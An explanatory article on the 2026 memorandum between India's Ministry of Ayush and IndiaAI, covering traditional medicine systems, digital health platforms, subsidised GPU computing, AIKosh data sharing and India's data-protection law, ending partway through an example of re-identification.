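# The Ministry of Ayush and IndiaAI memorandum on artificial intelligence in Indian traditional medicine

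## Ayush medicine and the IndiaAI programme

On 31 July 2026, India's Ministry of Ayush, which oversees traditional medicine, announced that it had signed a memorandum of understanding with IndiaAI, the body that carries out the government's artificial-intelligence programme. According to IANS's *AYUSH ministry partners with IndiaAI to accelerate innovation, research* (2026), the ministry will share health research data and AI models on AIKosh, IndiaAI's online repository, and the Ayush sector will get subsidised access to powerful computers.

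### The systems called Ayush

The name Ayush began as an acronym for Ayurveda, Yoga and Naturopathy, Unani, Siddha and Homoeopathy. The government gave the name to a department in 2003, added Sowa-Rigpa to its remit in 2010, and made it a ministry in November 2014. Official lists count yoga and naturopathy as one system, for a total of six.

- Ayurveda is the classical medicine of the Indian subcontinent, and its founding Sanskrit treatises are roughly two thousand years old. Practitioners prescribe preparations of plants, minerals and sometimes metals, along with diets, massage and purges.
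- Yoga, in its medical use, means postures, breathing exercises and meditation. Naturopaths avoid drugs and rely on diet, fasting, baths, mud packs and sunlight; much of their practice came from nineteenth-century Europe.
- Unani takes its name from the Arabic word for "Greek". It descends from Hippocrates and Galen by way of Arab and Persian physicians, who traced illness to four humours, and its treatments are mainly herbal compounds, diet and procedures such as cupping.
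- Siddha is the medicine of the Tamil south. It shares much of its theory with Ayurveda but has its own literature in Tamil and makes heavier use of mercury, sulphur and other minerals.
- Sowa-Rigpa is Tibetan medicine, which survives in India mostly in Himalayan districts such as Ladakh. Practitioners read the pulse and the urine and prescribe pills with many plant ingredients.
- Homoeopathy is German. Samuel Hahnemann devised it in the 1790s on the principle that a substance which causes symptoms in a healthy person will, in minute amounts, cure the same symptoms in a sick one.

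These systems rest on very different kinds of claim. A herbal medicine contains a dose of chemical compounds that may help or harm the body. A pharmacologist can isolate the compounds, measure them in the blood and check for liver damage or interactions with other drugs. Yoga combines exercise and attention, so its claims concern behaviour. These claims are consistent with known biology, but a convincing placebo is hard to design because people know when they are doing yoga.

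A homoeopathic remedy marked 30C almost certainly contains no molecules of its starting substance, so any effect beyond placebo would need a mechanism unknown to chemistry. The remedy has been diluted to one part in a hundred thirty times, a total dilution factor of 10⁶⁰. A mole, the standard quantity in chemistry (18 grams in the case of water), contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules. After twelve of these dilutions, a factor of 10²⁴, an average of 0.6 molecules would remain from a full mole of the starting substance.

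This affects how to interpret anything labelled "Ayush data". A good trial of yoga for back pain is not evidence that a 30C homeopathic pill works, and pooling figures across the sector can make it unclear which system they describe.

### Dosha and prakriti

Much of the AI work on Ayurveda concerns two ideas from its theory of the body. Ayurvedic physicians explain health in terms of three principles, called doshas, and attribute illness to an imbalance among them. Vata stands for movement and dryness, pitta for heat and digestion, and kapha for solidity and moisture.

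Prakriti is a person's inborn proportion of the three doshas. The usual scheme has seven types. One dosha dominates in three of them, two dominate together in another three, and all three are in balance in the seventh. A practitioner judges the type from build, skin, hair, appetite, sleep and temperament. A thin, restless person with dry skin would typically count as vata. The judgement affects treatment, so two patients with the same complaint may receive different diets and medicines.

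According to the Free Press Journal's *2025*, a national government campaign recorded over 12.9 million prakriti assessments against a target of 10 million. No laboratory test defines a dosha, so each assessment is an opinion or a questionnaire score, and collecting more of them does not by itself make the category better defined.

### The ministry and its network

The ministry oversees education, research, drug quality and care across the Ayush systems, according to *India's Traditional Medicine Systems* (2025), a briefing from the government's Press Information Bureau. Its largest scheme, the National Ayush Mission, pays state governments to upgrade dispensaries and place Ayush services in ordinary public health facilities. By 2024, the facilities with these services included 2,375 primary health centres and 306 district hospitals.

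Five research councils and twelve national institutes work under the ministry, and two national commissions set standards for colleges, teachers and hospitals. But public health in India is a state responsibility and the states recruit staff, as the minister told parliament in a reply covered by Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir Has 5,564 Registered AYUSH Practitioners; Recruitment Responsibility Lies With UT*. The ministry therefore depends on the states for much of the patient data it might want to share.

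The same reply put the number of registered practitioners at 771,626, up from about 755,780 in 2024:

| System | Registered practitioners | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Homoeopathy | 364,729 | 47.3% |
| Ayurveda | 350,174 | 45.4% |
| Unani | 48,242 | 6.3% |
| Siddha | 8,386 | 1.1% |
| Sowa-Rigpa | 95 | 0.01% |

Homoeopaths are the largest group, although the ministry's publicity is mostly about Ayurveda and yoga. Yoga and naturopathy are not listed separately, and the five counts already add up to the total.

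The latest count, from a parliamentary reply of 4 August 2026, is 3,648 hospitals and 40,269 dispensaries offering Ayush outpatient care (Prokerala, *12,500 dispensaries upgraded as Ayush Wellness Centres*, 2026). The 2024 count was 3,844 hospitals and 36,848 dispensaries.

The ministry's budget for 2026–27 is Rs 4,408.93 crore, according to The Week's *Union Budget 2026* (2026). A crore is ten million, so this is about 44 billion rupees, 20% more than the previous year's revised estimate. But allocations are a poor guide to spending. Official tables from PIB show that the National Ayush Mission had a budget of Rs 1,275 crore in 2025–26 and spent Rs 738 crore, according to provisional figures. Ayurgyan, the scheme that funds outside research and further training, had Rs 50 crore and spent under Rs 38 crore.

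### Ayush Grid

The ministry was building digital systems well before it signed any agreement with IndiaAI. These systems are part of Ayush Grid, a programme of linked services intended as the IT backbone of the whole sector. The ministry conceived the programme in 2018, according to *Traditional Medicine Systems of BIMSTEC Member States* (2023), a survey of countries around the Bay of Bengal. The plan was to gather live data on services, products, education, production and market demand. TheIndiaPost's *Ministry of Ayush Drives Digital Transformation with ‘Ayush Grid’* (2026) reported the official launch in August 2026.

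By July 2026 the programme had 24 platforms, including a marketplace for medicinal plants and a site for investors. Some already used AI. NDTV (2026) reported that at a summit in Delhi in February 2026 the ministry showed chatbots and a tool called Yoga Posture AI, which checks how a user holds a pose.

The platform closest to patients is the Ayush Hospital Management Information System, or A-HMIS. Staff use it to register patients, keep their health records and make referrals, and it connects to the Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission, the national scheme for linking health records. Its reach is uncertain. IndiaAI put it at over 12,000 centres in January 2026, while SuperKalam's *Progress achieved under digital initiative* (2026), a coaching site's digest of an official release from July, gives 5,386 facilities. The higher figure may include centres that have enrolled but do not yet use the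 system. The August reply counts roughly 44,000 hospitals and dispensaries, so A-HMIS reaches a little over a quarter of them by the higher figure and about an eighth by the lower.

The National AYUSH Morbidity and Standardized Terminologies Electronic (NAMASTE) portal holds standard terms and codes for the disorders that Ayurveda, Siddha and Unani physicians diagnose. It exists because software can make little use of records from thousands of clinics if each clinic names diseases in its own way. For example, physicians usually match diabetes with madhumeha, one of a group of urinary disorders that Ayurveda calls prameha. If one clinic enters "prameha", another "madhumeha" and a third "diabetes" for the same disease, software will count three conditions.

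In February 2025, the World Health Organization released an international counterpart, a module for those three systems in its International Classification of Diseases. The Ministry of Ayush's *Integration of AI into Ayush* (2025) explains that a physician can now enter both a traditional code and a conventional one for the same patient. Rajesh Kotecha, the ministry's top civil servant, has argued that standard terms will make Ayush treatments part of wider digital health systems, according to IANS's *Ayush aims to become integral part of broader digital health ecosystems* (2026). The module does not cover homoeopathy, which has nearly half the registered practitioners. The codes make records comparable, but two physicians can still examine the same patient and choose different codes.

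The Ayush Research Portal holds published studies, not patient records. SuperKalam puts the number at over 43,000. The portal is useful for finding out what researchers have tried, but inclusion does not guarantee a paper's quality.

### IndiaAI

The Union Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore, or about 104 billion rupees, according to PIB's *Transforming Healthcare Delivery Through Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The budget covers five years, and its yearly average is less than half of the Ayush ministry's annual allocation.

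The memorandum mainly concerns two of the mission's seven parts, one that supplies computing capacity and one that runs the datasets platform, AIKosh. The other five develop Indian AI models, promote applications in fields such as health and farming, train people, finance start-ups, and fund work on safe and trustworthy AI. In January 2026, before the memorandum, the applications branch opened a contest with the Ayush ministry and the ministry for small businesses. The contest included a call for AI tools that work with A-HMIS. The winner may receive a work contract worth up to Rs 1 crore.

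IndiaAI describes itself as an "Independent Business Division" of the Digital India Corporation, a not-for-profit company under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), though news reports often treat it as a ministry or an agency in its own right. It carries out the IndiaAI mission and has no power to license medicines or make rules about health data. In practice, there is little separation between the division and the ministry. Sudeep Srivastava, who signed the memorandum for IndiaAI, is both the mission's chief operating officer and a joint secretary at MeitY, according to BioSpectrum's *Ministry of Ayush and IndiaAI sign MoU on harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

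### Datasets, models and chips

A dataset is a collection of records that a computer can process. An Ayush dataset might be a table with one row for each clinic visit and columns for the patient's age, symptoms, diagnosis code, treatment and condition a month later. It might also be a set of plant photographs or the text of old manuscripts.

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. To train one, developers feed it examples from a dataset, compare its output with the recorded answers, and have the computer adjust the numbers to reduce the error, repeating this many times. Anyone with a copy of the program and its final numbers can apply the trained model to new cases without seeing the original records. The model reproduces the patterns in those records, including the habits and mistakes of the people who filled them in.

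A language model is trained on text to predict the next fragment of a word from everything before it. With enough text and further training on good answers, it can summarise, translate and hold a conversation. The ministry has such uses in mind for its own library, and IANS's *Ayush Ministry exploring AI across healthcare, research, education, information services* (2026) describes a generative-AI assistant that helps researchers navigate the Ayush Research Portal. A language model can also produce a fluent but false answer, because a likely sentence is not necessarily true.

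A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip first designed to draw images. It suits model training because it does thousands of simple calculations at once, and training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. The number of GPUs a project needs varies widely. A program that sorts a few thousand questionnaires into prakriti types will train on an ordinary laptop in minutes. Adapting an existing language model to Ayurvedic texts may take a handful of GPUs for hours or days, and building a leading model from scratch takes many thousands for weeks or months. Cheaper computing therefore makes a good deal of difference to a project that adapts a language model, but little to one that sorts questionnaires.

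## What the memorandum commits each side to

The text of the memorandum does not appear to be public. The available information about its terms comes from press reports of two partly overlapping official statements, one from each ministry. IANS reported the Ayush ministry's statement, which focuses on the areas of work and the cheaper computing. MeitY's statement, the basis of ANI's *IndiaAI, Ayush Ministry Partner for AI in Traditional Healthcare* (2026), adds the agreement's length, a renewal clause and a financial clause.

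### The signatories and the date

Kavita Jain signed for the Ministry of Ayush and Sudeep Srivastava for IndiaAI. Both are joint secretaries, a senior civil-service rank two steps below the official who heads a ministry. BioSpectrum also lists Jain as chief vigilance officer, the official responsible for looking into corruption in an Indian ministry. Joint secretaries can direct work inside their own ministries but not in the state health departments, which the Ayush ministry relies on for much of its patient data.

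The memorandum was announced on July 31 but may have been signed earlier. IANS published its report by 11:30 that morning, citing a statement issued the same day, but neither IANS nor ANI reports when Jain and Srivastava signed. Any gap is probably small and matters only for working out when the agreement expires, which should be in late July 2028 or a little before.

### Four areas of work

The partnership is to focus on research, capacity building, medicinal plants and drug administration. This list looks adapted from one the ministry already had. *AYUSH Ministry inks MoU with BHASHINI to enhance multilingual digital healthcare services* (Rajput, 2026) lists the fields of Ayush Grid, the ministry's digital services programme, as healthcare, capacity building, research, drug administration and related sectors.

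"Capacity building" is official language for training people. In Indian government usage, "drug administration" normally means regulating medicines rather than giving them to patients. It includes licensing manufacturers, testing samples and acting against false advertisements. An AI system might help there by checking advertisements for illegal claims, or by flagging a batch of dried roots that does not match the plant on the label, though neither statement proposes anything so specific.

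The ministry already has software in most of these areas. In September 2026 IANS listed the ministry's chatbots, including one for managing students at Ayush colleges and another, e-CHARAK, that assists the trade in medicinal plants. None of them deals with the regulation of medicines, so work under the memorandum would have the least to build on in that area.

Healthcare is first on the Ayush Grid list but is not among the memorandum's four areas. Patient care may still be included through research, since hospital records are the obvious source of data for it. Both statements mention healthcare applications in general terms but contain no commitment to any particular tool for clinics.

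### Data from one side, computing from the other

The ministry has to join AIKosh, IndiaAI's online repository, and share "eligible" health research artefacts there. These artefacts can be datasets, metadata (descriptions of a dataset, such as what each column means and how staff collected the data), AI models, toolkits or use cases. According to ANI, the artefacts must be anonymised and their users must follow the relevant regulations.

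The reports give no list of datasets, minimum number or deadline, and do not explain who decides what is eligible. Because a use case counts as an artefact, the ministry could satisfy the reported wording by uploading a few written project descriptions and a small table. It could also do so by releasing millions of anonymised records of clinic visits, which would be far more useful to researchers.

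In return, people in the Ayush sector may use GPUs and other high-performance computers through IndiaAI at subsidised rates, "subject to defined service-level agreements". A service-level agreement is a contract that sets how much computing capacity a provider must supply, for how many hours, how quickly it must repair faults, and what the customer gets back if the provider fails to meet these terms. Any firm obligation to supply computing would therefore be in those later agreements. The memorandum, as reported, does not reserve any computing time for Ayush projects.

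ANI reports that the partnership "requires" the ministry to share data, while Ayush stakeholders "can" get computing through IndiaAI. This makes the ministry's commitment sound stronger, though that may only be the reporter's phrasing. The two contributions do benefit different groups. The data would go to researchers, start-ups and universities in general, including software companies with no connection to traditional medicine. The computing is offered to the Ayush sector, which in many cases could have applied to IndiaAI anyway. AyurParam, a language model for Ayurveda, was trained before the memorandum existed.

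### Legal force

A memorandum of understanding records in writing what two parties intend to do together and who will do what. Organisations sign one either as a step towards a contract or because they do not want a contract. To decide whether a memorandum is binding, an Indian court would look beyond its title. It would consider whether the wording shows that the parties meant to bind themselves, and whether each side gives something in return for the other's promise, which the Indian Contract Act of 1872 generally requires.

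A promise of data in exchange for a promise of cheap computing could count as such a return, so the absence of money does not by itself make the memorandum unenforceable. The exclusion of liability matters more. ANI reports that neither ministry takes on any financial commitment or liability under the collaboration. If the Ayush ministry uploads nothing, or if Ayush researchers wait a year for their chips, the disappointed side presumably cannot claim compensation.

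A lawsuit would be odd in any case, because the two ministries are parts of the same national government, which goes to court as a single party, the Union of India. The Digital India Corporation, the company IndiaAI belongs to, is a separate legal person, but the person who signed for it is also a MeitY official. A serious disagreement would most likely go to more senior civil servants, and the practical penalty for doing nothing would be embarrassment.

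The lack of money affects the data more immediately. Someone has to remove names and addresses from the records, reconcile the diagnosis codes, write the documentation and answer users' questions. The memorandum provides no budget for this work, so the ministry must use existing staff or pay from its own schemes. It has some room to do so, because about Rs 12 crore of the 2025–26 budget for Ayurgyan, its scheme for outside research and training, went unspent, but officials would still have to choose to spend it on data.

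The clause is compatible with the promise of discounted computing. The discount comes out of the budget that the cabinet gave the IndiaAI Mission in 2024, so IndiaAI can offer it to an Ayurveda college without giving the Ayush ministry anything.

### The renewal clause

The memorandum runs for two years at first and has what ANI calls an "automatic renewal clause upon mutual consensus". Automatic renewal usually means that an agreement continues unless a party cancels it. If both parties must first agree, the renewal is not automatic in that sense.

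The reported wording fits at least two readings. It may mean that the memorandum continues unless one side objects, or that the two sides can extend it by exchanging letters, without negotiating a new document. If neither side acted, the memorandum would continue indefinitely under the first reading and lapse in 2028 under the second.

The mission's budget may matter more than the clause. Its five years of funding run out in about March 2029, roughly eight months after the memorandum's first term ends. A second term would run to the middle of 2030, with no approved money for discounted computing for more than a year of it unless the government extended the mission.

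### Two agreements from May 2026

IndiaAI had signed a very similar memorandum less than three months earlier with the Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR), the country's main public body for biomedical research. News On AIR's *India AI and ICMR sign MoU to accelerate responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reported on 7 May that the two had signed that day in New Delhi.

IndiaAI made the same exchange with the Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR), which agreed to provide health data for AIKosh in return for subsidised computing. The qualification about "defined service-level agreements" appears word for word in The Manufacturing Frontier's *IndiaAI and ICMR Sign MoU to Accelerate Responsible AI Adoption in Healthcare*. The core of the Ayush memorandum is evidently a template that IndiaAI uses with health bodies.

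The ICMR agreement, however, is more specific about the data. According to TelecomTalk (2026), the council will contribute anonymised, ethics-approved datasets, along with models and toolkits developed under its Medical Information Data for AI Solutions (MIDAS) framework. Ethics approval means that a committee has examined how researchers obtained the data and what they may do with it. This is separate from anonymisation, because a hospital can strip the names from records it had no permission to share. The reports of the Ayush memorandum mention neither ethics approval nor a framework comparable to MIDAS, though the word "eligible" might cover some of this.

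ICMR and IndiaAI also agreed to develop AI tools together for public-health priorities, using ICMR's figures on which diseases do the most harm in India. That gives them a way to choose projects, whereas the Ayush memorandum has four areas of work but no reported method for deciding what to build in them.

The Ayush ministry's own agreement in May was with the Digital India BHASHINI Division, the part of MeitY's operations that supplies translation and speech software for Indian languages. Lokmat Times' *Ayush Ministry signs MoU with BHASHINI for multilingual translation* (2026) dates the announcement to 14 May. The ministry proposed to offer its portals and AI tools in all 22 languages in the Eighth Schedule of the constitution. The two sides would also develop standard translations of Ayush terms and language datasets for training models on those terms.

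| | Ayush and IndiaAI | ICMR and IndiaAI | Ayush and BHASHINI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 31 July 2026 | 7 May 2026 | 14 May 2026 |
| From the health body | Eligible anonymised datasets, metadata, models, toolkits, use cases | Anonymised, ethics-approved datasets; models; toolkits | Portals, standard terms, language data |
| From the technology body | AIKosh and subsidised computing | AIKosh and subsidised computing | Translation and speech software |
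| Joint development | None reported | AI tools for public-health priorities | Terminology and language models |
| Term | Two years, renewable | Not reported | Not reported |
| Money | No commitment or liability | Not reported | Not reported |

The two-year term and the money clause may well be standard too. Reporters often leave out such clauses, so their absence from coverage of the May agreements is weak evidence that the Ayush terms are unusual.

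The BHASHINI agreement is the easiest of the three to check, because anyone can open an Ayush portal and see whether it works in Tamil or Assamese. Rajput reported that the yoga portal and the main Ayush Grid portal already had a version of the translation software before the signing, which made the target realistic. By 19 September the ministry had announced that Ayush Grid portals were available in 22 languages. No account of the IndiaAI memorandum mentions a comparable target.

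### IndiaAI's computing scheme

IndiaAI mostly rents its chips from data-centre companies, which bid to join the scheme at stated prices. IndiaAI approves applications from users, and the government pays part of the cost of each approved project. In an August opinion column, *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) put the number of GPUs at more than 38,000 and the subsidised price at about Rs 65 an hour.

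The stock of chips should grow. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported in October that 14 companies had bid successfully to supply more, from makers including Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon's cloud business. Judging by the headline, these companies will probably also sell capacity to foreign customers.

Sahdev says the offer is for Indian start-ups and researchers. When the scheme opened in 2025, it also admitted students, small businesses and public bodies, and the government covered up to 40% of the price. An Ayurveda college or one of the ministry's research councils would easily qualify. The memorandum refers more loosely to "stakeholders from the AYUSH sector", which leaves open whether a large manufacturer of herbal medicines could get the discount.

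ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) gives a total of 93.18 lakh (about 9.3 million) GPU-hours for 237 approved projects, an average of about 39,000 each. Allocations probably vary widely, with a few big projects taking most of the time.

All those hours would occupy 38,000 chips for only about ten days. The total therefore probably leaves out the 20 Indian foundation models (general-purpose models that others can adapt) that the mission supports separately. Eight of those are small language models, but the other twelve are large models that handle more than text, and one large model can use millions of chip-hours. The small total also gives little reason to think that small projects are competing for scarce chips, although the wait for a particular type of GPU could still be long.

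### What it costs to train an Ayurveda model

AyurParam is a useful test of what the discount is worth. Its developers trained it in about two days on one node of H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip designed for AI work in data centres, and a node is a single server, which usually holds eight of them. If this one did, the training took

8 GPUs × 48 hours = 384 GPU-hours,

and at Rs 65 an hour the cost would be Rs 24,960, or less than 300 US dollars.

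That price is a general figure for the scheme, and an H100 is likely to cost more than the typical chip. At three times the price, the bill would still be only about Rs 75,000. If Rs 65 is the price after the government pays 40%, the full price is about Rs 108 an hour and the full bill about Rs 41,600, so the subsidy saves the developers less than Rs 17,000.

The final training run is only part of the work, of course. Developers try different settings, discover mistakes in their data and start again. They also need chips to run the finished model whenever someone asks it a question, and this can easily become the larger expense:

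| Use | GPU-hours | Cost at Rs 65 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One training run on AyurParam's scale | 384 | Rs 24,960 |
| Ten such runs | 3,840 | Rs 249,600 |
| One GPU available day and night for a year | 8,760 | Rs 569,400 |
| Average project in the IndiaAI scheme | about 39,300 | about Rs 2,556,000 |

Keeping one chip available for a year costs almost 23 times as much as the training run. All these sums are small for a ministry. Ayurgyan's annual budget of Rs 50 crore would pay for 20,000 training runs like AyurParam's.

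So computing was not the main obstacle for a model of this size. The cost was low because the developers adapted an existing language model. They had to add material about Ayurveda, and cheaper chips do not reduce the time this takes from people who can read the classical texts and recognise a wrong answer.

Sahdev makes a similar point about the whole IndiaAI Mission. Citing an analysis by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, he notes that computing subsidies make up more than 40% of the mission's budget. He argues that this is the wrong priority, because competition among chip and cloud companies is already making computing cheaper, while nobody else will collect India's data for it. Chip subsidies mostly give the country a few years' head start on hardware that soon goes out of date.

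The argument is persuasive for small Ayurveda models. It is weaker for projects that need a lot of computing, such as training speech recognition on consultations in many languages. A government college with no GPUs and no simple way to buy time from a cloud company could also benefit more from a list of approved suppliers than from the discount. But the memorandum does have the imbalance that Sahdev complains of, because its computing side draws on a funded national scheme, while its data side depends on whatever time and money the Ayush ministry can find.

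### August to December 2026

On 19 September, seven weeks after the announcement, IANS reported that the ministry said its artefacts were now available on AIKosh. That meets the ministry's reported commitment in form, but the value of the material depends on what the ministry uploaded.

The September statement reports less on computing. It says that the collaborations with IndiaAI and BHASHINI were creating "opportunities" to explore advanced computing, among other things, but it does not name an Ayush project that had received subsidised chips or give a number of computing hours. This is not yet a sign of failure, because two months would have been a short time to sign a service-level agreement, apply and start work.

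In late October the ministry announced a contest for AI in Ayurveda, which does not cover the other Ayush systems. BioSpectrum India reported it on the 29th in *Ayush Ministry launches National Innovation Challenge to encourage use of AI*. Press reports do not seem to cover the prizes, the entry rules, the closing date or whether entrants will get IndiaAI's chips and the data on AIKosh. It is also unclear whether IndiaAI is involved, so it would be premature to count the contest as a result of the memorandum.

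These details matter because contests are one of the main ways IndiaAI funds health projects. Its joint contest with the Ayush ministry in January, before the memorandum, offered a work contract of up to Rs 1 crore. A larger cancer programme was launched on 1 December with the National Cancer Grid, a network of cancer centres. According to Prokerala's *IndiaAI Mission launches CATCH 2.0 to spur AI-driven cancer care solutions* (2026), up to ten teams can receive as much as Rs 50 lakh each to pilot their tools, and up to seven successful teams may then qualify for as much as Rs 1 crore each to expand. If every team received the maximum, the programme would pay out Rs 12 crore.

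The cancer teams must also test whether their tools work on real patients, a step called clinical validation. The larger grants come only after the pilots. The first edition, launched in August 2025, drew 299 applications for ten awards, and the winners are now at the validation stage.

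## Sharing Ayush health data through AIKosh

The memorandum, as reported, leaves most practical questions about data to AIKosh's own rules. The platform opened on 6 March 2025, according to Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Datasets Platform*. Sachdeva's *Accessing AI Data* puts its budget at Rs 199.55 crore, under 2% of the IndiaAI Mission's total, compared with Rs 4,563.36 crore for computing.

### From upload to download

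An official who wanted to post an Ayush dataset would go through roughly these steps:

1. The official opens an account through one of the government's sign-on services.
2. The ministry, or one of its research councils, registers as an organisation. AIKosh asks for an address, a logo and one document such as a tax registration, and its staff approve or reject the request.
3. A member of the organisation with the role of "contributor" uploads the file, describes it, and chooses an access level and a licence.
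4. The organisation's administrator and a platform administrator verify the upload.

It is unclear how much the last step involves. According to AIKosh's *Terms of Use*, the platform "does not actively pre-screen Content", though it may remove material later. The administrators may only check that the file opens and the description is complete. The contributor is responsible for having the right to share the data, and AIKosh does not guarantee that anything on the site is accurate.

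AIKosh's *User Manual* describes tools for anonymising data and an "AI Readiness Score" meant to help developers judge whether a dataset is usable, though a usable dataset can still contain many wrong diagnoses.

Datasets on AIKosh can be open, restricted or private. Any registered user can download an open dataset. A restricted dataset appears in searches, but each download needs the contributor's consent. Only the contributor can see or download a private dataset. The terms do not limit downloads to Indians, although the sign-on services probably keep out most people abroad. A foreign company with an Indian subsidiary should have little trouble getting access.

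The contributor picks a licence from a menu of common ones. Government bodies also have their own licence, the Government Open Data License India, which was introduced in 2017 for non-sensitive public data, according to PIB's *Democratising AI in India* (2026). It allows commercial use as long as the user credits the source.

AIKosh has grown quickly from about 300 datasets and 80 models at its start. PIB counted 7,541 datasets and 273 models in February 2026. By 2 August, according to Sachdeva, it had 13,970 datasets, 329 models, 26,951 registered users and 55,706 downloads. Sachdeva questions whether anyone can verify data arriving at this rate and proposes a specialist team to do it. Downloads average about four per dataset, or fewer if the total includes models, which suggests that many datasets have hardly any users.

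### What the ministry could share

The ministry and its research councils have several collections, in very different condition:

- A-HMIS has the records closest to treatment, though counts of the centres on it range from 5,386 to over 12,000. Staff also use it to track medicine stocks, as Rajput (2026), in *Ayush Ministry launches digital tools to strengthen healthcare services*, reported, and the ministry could share stock figures with no risk to patients.
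- The NAMASTE portal collects reports of why patients came to a clinic, from a small number of places.
- DRAVYA is a database of medicinal substances, launched on 23 September 2025 by the Central Council for Research in Ayurvedic Sciences (CCRAS). The first phase covers 100 substances, according to Rajput (2025), in *AYUSH Ministry launches DRAVYA portal to catalogue 100 medicinal substances*. Each profile combines material from classical texts with botany, chemistry, pharmacology and safety information, and anyone can read it.
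- CCRAS has surveyed medicinal plants since 1969 and keeps pressed specimens, according to CCRAS's *Medicinal Plant Research*. Photographs of correctly named specimens would be useful for training software to recognise plants.
- The Clinical Trials Registry of India has an Ayurveda dataset, which the ministry launched in July 2021 (PIB's *Minister of Ayush Shri Kiren Rijiju launches five Important Portals* (2021) covers the event). A registration describes what researchers planned to do and may not include the results.
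- A CCRAS institute in Hyderabad has a library of 18,691 books, along with journals and manuscripts, and equipment to digitise them, according to CCRAS's *Literary Research*.

NAMASTE has the best public documentation of the collections, but few facilities report to it. In the Ministry of Ayush's *NAMASTE Portal* (2024), a reply to parliament on 29 November 2024, the minister said that 218 hospitals, dispensaries and practitioners had registered since October 2017 and 175 were reporting every month. India had about 40,700 Ayush hospitals and dispensaries that year, so roughly one in 230 was reporting.

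These units are also a poor sample of the country. Of the 105 Ayurveda units on the ministry's list, 66 are in Delhi, and at least three of those appear twice. Many of the others are government research institutes, where patients and record-keeping probably differ from those at a village dispensary.

The totals contain errors too. The reply gives the number of outpatient entries for each state and union territory (a region that the national government administers more directly). For the union territories, none of the four printed totals matches the rows above it:

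| Outpatient entries, union territories | Ayurveda | Siddha | Unani | Homoeopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the rows | 2,600,653 | 573,817 | 919,544 | 63,968 |
| Printed total | 2,746,657 | 655,740 | 655,740 | 116,969 |

The homoeopathy total for the states is 960,059 too low because it leaves out every state listed before Kerala. With the sums corrected, the portal had about 16.2 million outpatient entries. Someone should check the underlying records before a developer trains anything on them, although mistakes in a summary table do not prove that the records are wrong.

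The ministry spent only about Rs 99 lakh (9.9 million rupees) building and maintaining the portal over the two phases to 2024.

### The artefacts announced in September 2026

IANS's report of the ministry's 19 September statement does not include the names, number or access levels of the artefacts on AIKosh. Searching the platform would help find these details, since everyone can see both open and restricted artefacts.

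The ministry could most easily have posted material that contains no patient data, such as DRAVYA profiles or plant lists. It could also have copied tables that were already public, such as those in *Ayush Hospitals & Bed Strength and Dispensaries in India* (2023), a catalogue on the government's open-data site. The announcement is therefore not evidence that researchers can now get A-HMIS records.

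Developers want such records. In the Ayush contest that AIKosh hosted from January to March 2026, IndiaAI asked entrants for tools that use "large-scale historical data" to forecast health risks and recommend treatments. A hundred profiles of medicinal substances would not be enough data for these tools.

### "Eligible" and "anonymised"

MeitY's account of the memorandum, as ANI reported it in *IndiaAI, Ayush Ministry Partner for AI in Traditional Healthcare*, uses the phrase "eligible anonymised health research artefacts". Medical Dialogues' *Ayush Ministry Partners with IndiaAI to Strengthen Digital Health*, which follows the Ayush ministry's statement, has the same phrase without "anonymised". The memorandum has no published definition of "eligible" or "anonymised".

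The omission probably makes little difference for datasets, because AIKosh describes itself as a platform for non-personal and anonymised datasets only. It could matter more for models, because AIKosh's terms have no equivalent condition for them, and a model trained on identifiable records can sometimes reproduce parts of those records.

"Eligible" may refer to a selection process inside government. In March 2026 MeitY was setting up 50 units in ministries and departments to select valuable non-personal data for AIKosh, according to CIO Insider's *MeitY to Establish AI Curation Teams in 50 Vital Ministries* (2026). If the Ayush ministry has one, its staff would be the natural choice to decide which data is eligible.

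The most relevant official definition of "anonymised" is in the Health Data Management Policy of 2020, written for the national health-records scheme that A-HMIS connects to. Under this definition, the data must be irreversibly changed so that nobody can identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used. Deleting names alone does not meet this standard.

Some research repositories abroad have stricter procedures than AIKosh. ELIXIR Luxembourg's *Access levels* allows open access only if nobody can identify a person directly or indirectly, and a committee reviews requests for more sensitive data. The University of Bristol's *Accessing research data held in the repository* also requires participants' consent to open sharing. Contributors make these decisions on AIKosh, so an Ayush research council could voluntarily adopt the same rules.

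### The data-protection law

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 covers digital data about any identifiable person. Unlike European law, it has no special category for health data. The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025, and most duties are due to begin eighteen months later, in May 2027. Until then, rules from 2011 protect medical records held by companies, but they were not written for government clinics. The right to privacy that the Supreme Court recognised in 2017 does apply to those clinics.

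Under the Act, an organisation can use personal data only with the person's consent or on one of a short list of other grounds, such as a medical emergency. It must explain what data it wants and why, and the person can later withdraw consent. A parent or guardian must consent for anyone under 18. An organisation that fails to take reasonable security measures can face a penalty of up to Rs 250 crore.

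Suppose a woman gives her details to an Ayurveda clinic for treatment of back pain. Her consent covers only the treatment, so to use her data for research, the ministry would need either new consent or the Act's exemption for research and statistics. The exemption applies only if nobody uses the data to make a decision about her in particular and the researchers follow standards set out in the rules. They may use only the data they need, must make reasonable efforts to keep it accurate and secure, and must not keep it longer than the research requires.

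This could work for a named team with a defined project, but it is poorly suited to open downloads because the ministry cannot know whether thousands of strangers will store their copies safely or delete them.

Anonymised data falls outside the Act because it no longer concerns an identifiable person. This gives anyone who wants to share records a strong reason to anonymise them, but the Act does not define anonymisation or provide a test for it. A 2019 bill would have made unauthorised re-identification a crime punishable by up to three years in prison, but the 2023 Act dropped this offence. A person who re-identified a patient would then hold personal data and would still have all the ordinary duties that apply to it.

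### How a record without a name can identify someone

Re-identification means working out whom a record describes by combining details that seem harmless. In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the hospital records of the governor of Massachusetts in a supposedly anonymous dataset by matching date of birth, sex and postcode against a list of voters.

Here is an invented table of six patients:

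| Age | Village | Diagnosis | Also recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | A | Motor neurone disease | Depression |
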